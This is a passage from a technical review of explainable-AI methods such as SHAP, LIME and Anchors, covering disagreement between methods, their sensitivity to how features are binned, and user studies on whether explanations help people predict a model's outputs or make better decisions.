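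Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for completely different ones. They report essentially no correlation between the two, but their averages range from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. nuSHAP took 49 seconds per image on average, compared with 281 for SHAP, but was slower on several small datasets. The low overlap shows that the two scores measure different things, but not which is more useful, because the test had no independent standard to judge them against.

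This group calls a score "misleading" whenever it conflicts with the group's own definition of relevance. Someone who needs to know which features guarantee a prediction has good reason to use that definition, but not someone who wants to know why a patient's score is above average, which SHAP explains more directly.

### What if two methods disagree?

People who try several methods on the same prediction often get conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the same study compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Patel notes that practitioners tend to use improvised rules of thumb to choose between conflicting explanations.

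Two methods can disagree even when neither has made a mistake. LIME and SHAP gave different numbers for Model B partly because they treated absent features differently. Choosing the most plausible-looking explanation is risky because it favours what the user already believes, and the model may have learned something implausible.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is right either. For Model C, SHAP and LIME (with a width of 1) both assign the two symptoms large and equal importance, yet removing either one doesn't change the score. It is better to decide what the explanation is for and test that directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues did when they compared attributions with actual changes in the output.

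### How a feature is recorded changes its score

Preparing the data differently can also change an explanation. Suppose a model's score is simply a person's age, and the background data contain four people aged 30, 40, 50 and 60. The average score is 45, so age contributes −15 points for the 30-year-old and −5 for the 40-year-old. If an analyst groups ages into "under 50" and "50 or over" and represents the groups by 35 and 55, the average is still 45, but age now contributes −10 for both younger people. The explanation gives age less importance for the 30-year-old and more for the 40-year-old, even though the model's formula hasn't changed.

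In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) give an example from census data on income. For one person, age was the most important feature, but it dropped to fifth place when they grouped ages into 12 ranges of equal width and kept the model fixed.

In a larger experiment on 46,144 people in Virginia, they retrained the model each time they changed the groups. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. When it had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. Merging categories of race had a similar effect, and some mergers reduced its importance to nearly zero. Retraining makes these results harder to interpret, since a model that receives less detailed information may really use the feature less. A change of 20 places is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the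 data had only eight features and the ranking must have counted individual categories, such as each type of occupation, as separate entries.

Patel (2026) tested the effect of binning with a fixed model, the random forest from the earlier comparison of LIME and KernelSHAP. He grouped age into three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people, and explained the same 120 predictions each time. He also reran the explanations on unchanged data and measured how much they changed, to separate the effect of binning from sampling error.

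KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times this random variation across the six groupings. The factor reached 59 because KernelSHAP's random variation was tiny; the median change was only about two percentage points of predicted probability. LIME's attribution changed by more than its random variation under only two groupings, but this doesn't show that LIME is more robust, because its larger random variation could hide a bigger effect.

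Binning hardly changed the order of the features. The median correlation between the rankings before and after was at least 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Someone who only wants to know the most important features would rarely notice the binning, but someone comparing the size of age's contribution with that of occupation might.

These changes are smaller than those Hwang and colleagues found, probably in part because Patel kept the model fixed and treated each categorical feature as a single entry. When he trained a second forest on binned data, the change in SHAP's attribution for age roughly doubled.

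Checking the model's predictions wouldn't reveal the problem. Binning changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, and the model's overall performance barely fell. Yet for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the grouping, the predicted class stayed the same while KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by an amount that random variation would rarely produce.

Patel also proves that running KernelSHAP on the model with binned ages gives exactly the same result as explaining the original model after rounding the ages of both the person and the background data. Three bins of equal width treat everyone under 41.3 as 29.2 years old, so a 20-year-old gets a correct explanation of the prediction for a 29-year-old. To interpret the number, a reader needs to know how the analyst recorded age, as well as the model and background data.

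Researchers have shown that people can deliberately manipulate explanations. Hwang and colleagues recommend that auditors check both the model and how the data were prepared.

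## Do these explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Explanations sometimes help people predict what a model will do, but how much they help varies. The experiments that measured this for LIME and Anchors did not test SHAP. There is even less evidence that explanations improve people's decisions.

Agreeing with an explanation, predicting the model's output and making a good decision are different, and studies often measure only one. In Model B, many people would accept 35 points for the cough and 30 for the fever as a fair division of credit. But someone who adds the cough's 35 points to the base value of 25 would predict a score of 60 for a patient with only a cough, when the model outputs 10. Someone who predicts the model perfectly will still make bad decisions if they follow it when it is wrong.

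### Do people divide the credit as SHAP does?

In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to divide the credit in two tiny models. The first model's output was a sickness score, which was 5 for a person with only a cough or only a fever, 2 for a person with both, and 0 for a person with neither. Thirty people divided the 2 points of someone with both symptoms. Compared with a person who has neither, SHAP gives each symptom 1 point, the average of the 5 points it adds when it comes first and the 3 it subtracts when it comes second.

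The other model was a story about three men who won a dollar for each question the best of them got right. They got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they won $5, and 52 people decided how to divide it among the men. SHAP gives them $3, $2 and nothing, because the first two men share the first $4 equally and the best man gets the last dollar. In both tests, people agreed much more with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. The published comparison uses the most common answer in each group, so it doesn't show how many people disagreed.

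In the TreeSHAP paper, Lundberg and colleagues had 34 people divide Model A's 60-point rise into two numbers. These people also agreed with SHAP most often, even though their numbers didn't have to add up to 60.

These results are weak evidence for larger models, because the participants knew the whole model and could work out an answer. Nobody can do that for a model with a thousand trees and a hundred features, so there is no human answer to compare with SHAP's. As with Models A and C, an intuitive answer can also mislead. For example, the sickness score would rise from 2 to 5 if the cough went away.

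### What happened when students used Anchors?

In the 2018 Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 26 students predict a model's output. The students had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the census income data and the re-arrest data, each student looked at ten of the model's predictions without explanations and then predicted its output for ten new cases. They made predictions again after seeing one explanation, and once more after seeing two. Each student saw LIME explanations for one dataset and Anchors explanations for the other.

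The students also predicted how a model would answer 20 questions about each of two pictures, before and after seeing explanations. In all the tasks, they were told to make a prediction only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In the table, "Precision" is the share of their predictions that were right. "Answered" is the share of cases where they made a prediction, which the paper calls perceived coverage.

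| Task and number of explanations | Precision, LIME | Precision, Anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, Anchors | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Re-arrest, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Re-arrest, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
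| First picture | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second picture | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

Anchors users were faster than LIME users in every test and usually more precise. But LIME users were slightly more precise and answered more of the questions on the re-arrest data with one explanation and on the income data with two.

Multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives roughly the share of all cases that people predicted correctly. On the income data, this was 44% with no explanation, 61% with one LIME explanation and 43% with one Anchors explanation. Wrong predictions fell from about 36% of all cases with no explanation to none with Anchors. LIME users made more correct predictions than Anchors users in all six comparisons, so Anchors is the better choice mainly when a wrong prediction is worse than an "I don't know".

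These percentages come from small samples. An average of 13 students used each method on each task, so the 100% is based on about 56 answers. On the re-arrest data, students with one anchor gave only about 32 answers, so a single mistake would change their precision by three percentage points. All students first made predictions without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement over no explanation, but it can't account for the differences between LIME and Anchors.

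In a poll afterwards, 21 of the 26 students preferred Anchors, and 24 thought it made them more precise. The other two thought they were more precise with LIME, but they had done better with Anchors.

### What if people have to answer every question?

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) removed the "I don't know" option. They tested LIME, Anchors and three other methods on 32 undergraduates, some of whom took part twice, and collected 2,166 predictions in 39 tests. The models were neural networks that classified film reviews and census incomes.

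In one task, students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They predicted the outputs for those inputs again after studying the same 16 examples with explanations. In the other task, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted the model's output for an edited version, once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

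Hase and Bansal also made sure the model was wrong in half the cases in the first task. Otherwise, a student could score well by guessing the true answer without learning anything about the model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows divide the responses by data, and the last two by task.

| Responses | Accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME | Change with Anchors |
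|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Census incomes | 70.7% | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| New inputs | 69.7% | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +0.9 ± 10.5 |
| Edited inputs | 63.1% | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |

LIME's gain on the income data is the only one in the table that is clearly above zero. It could still be due to chance, because testing five methods on two kinds of data makes ten comparisons. Even if no method had any effect, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%. The intervals for LIME and Anchors also overlap widely, so the experiment doesn't show that LIME is better than Anchors.

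One of the film reviews shows why this test is hard for Anchors. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, a student could have answered "I don't know", but here the student had to guess. LIME was no more helpful, because it gave small weights to the words that changed even though changing them flipped the prediction to negative.

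The two studies are therefore compatible. Anchors can show people when they know enough to make a prediction, but don't help them predict cases the rule doesn't cover.

Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model's output more accurately when they rated the explanations higher. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in students' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people can predict what the model will do.

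### Are rules easier to use than weights?

A much larger experiment compared rules with weights, but did not use Anchors, LIME or SHAP. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms, then approximated each network with a small decision tree and with a linear model. They gave 340 people recruited online the tree, the linear weights or a mixture of both. Participants saw the explanation in some trials and had to rely on memory in others.

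For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. When the tree was hidden, accuracy fell to 63.9%. For wines, people working from memory were more accurate with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the wine data suited weights because its relationships were closer to linear, and that rules are harder to remember.

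People found it harder to change the network's classification than to predict it. When they had to flip its classification of a wine by changing one attribute, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, there was no clear difference between weights and rules.

These explanations described the whole model, while an anchor or a set of SHAP values describes one prediction, so the percentages don't apply directly to them. The experiment also excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test, so ordinary users might do worse. Still, the results make it hard to defend a general claim that rules are easier to understand than weights.

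### Can data scientists find faults with SHAP?

Data scientists often use SHAP to check a model before anyone relies on it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well this works by planting errors in census income data. For example, they changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at 38.

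They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine the data and model. Five used SHAP plots, and six used plots of a *generalised additive model*, which adds up a separate function of each feature. The participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, and only four noticed the one with age. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant reasoned that because SHAP was publicly available, it "must be doing something right".

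A survey of 197 data scientists then used the same data and models. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but considered it just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready to some degree.

Only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis meant in the plots for single predictions, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. These figures combine users of both tools, but SHAP users read the plots less accurately than the other group and found the task more demanding. SHAP also explained a different model, an ensemble of boosted trees, so these differences can't be attributed to the plots alone.

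Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists trust these tools too much. In their survey, many people approved a flawed model while misunderstanding its explanation. But the survey had no comparison group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations made people more willing to approve the model.

### Do SHAP explanations improve decisions?

Professionals often say they find SHAP useful. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports on heartbeats increased their trust in the model. They rated reports prepared by others, so the survey didn't test whether the reports improved their diagnoses. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most clinicians liked SHAP for a quick overview, and eight wanted to combine it with other explanations, such as anchors or examples of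 changes that would alter the prediction.

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports that, in everyday use, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their schedules, and those who looked more often were more satisfied. But satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look, and the study didn't check whether the nurses understood the explanations.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, measured decisions as well as opinions. They asked 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, to judge whether cases were risky. The cases came from five datasets on card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw the model's risk score, usually with a chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values. Over 3,735 reviews, the experiment compared eight rules for handling missing features against showing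 no explanation.

None of the eight versions clearly improved accuracy or saved time on difficult cases. With interventional SHAP, the odds of a correct decision were 24% lower than with no explanation. The standard error implies a range from about 47% lower to 9% higher, so a large benefit is unlikely. With conditional SHAP, the odds were almost unchanged, but the range runs from about 32% lower to 44% higher, so a useful improvement is still possible.

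Confidence rose more clearly. Conditional SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while interventional SHAP raised them by only 11%, which could easily be chance. The choice of rule for handling missing features can therefore affect how sure people feel without making them more accurate.

To make the charts appear quickly, the study generated them with a neural network trained to imitate KernelSHAP. The most important feature in its charts matched KernelSHAP's 80% of the time for interventional SHAP, but only 63% for conditional SHAP. Wrong charts may therefore have made some people more confident.

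Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the extra confidence as a risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily. Confirming this would require counting how often people accept wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)* lists this as *over-reliance*, separate from *under-reliance*, which is rejecting correct advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making (2026)* also recommends measuring whether people recover from the model's errors. It shows people the prediction and the explanation in separate stages, because the prediction alone may change their minds.

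The fraud study also tested whether automatic quality scores could replace experiments with people. One score measures how quickly a model becomes uncertain when the features with the largest attributions are removed. None of the scores was associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence. People were less confident when an explanation concentrated the attribution on a few features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.
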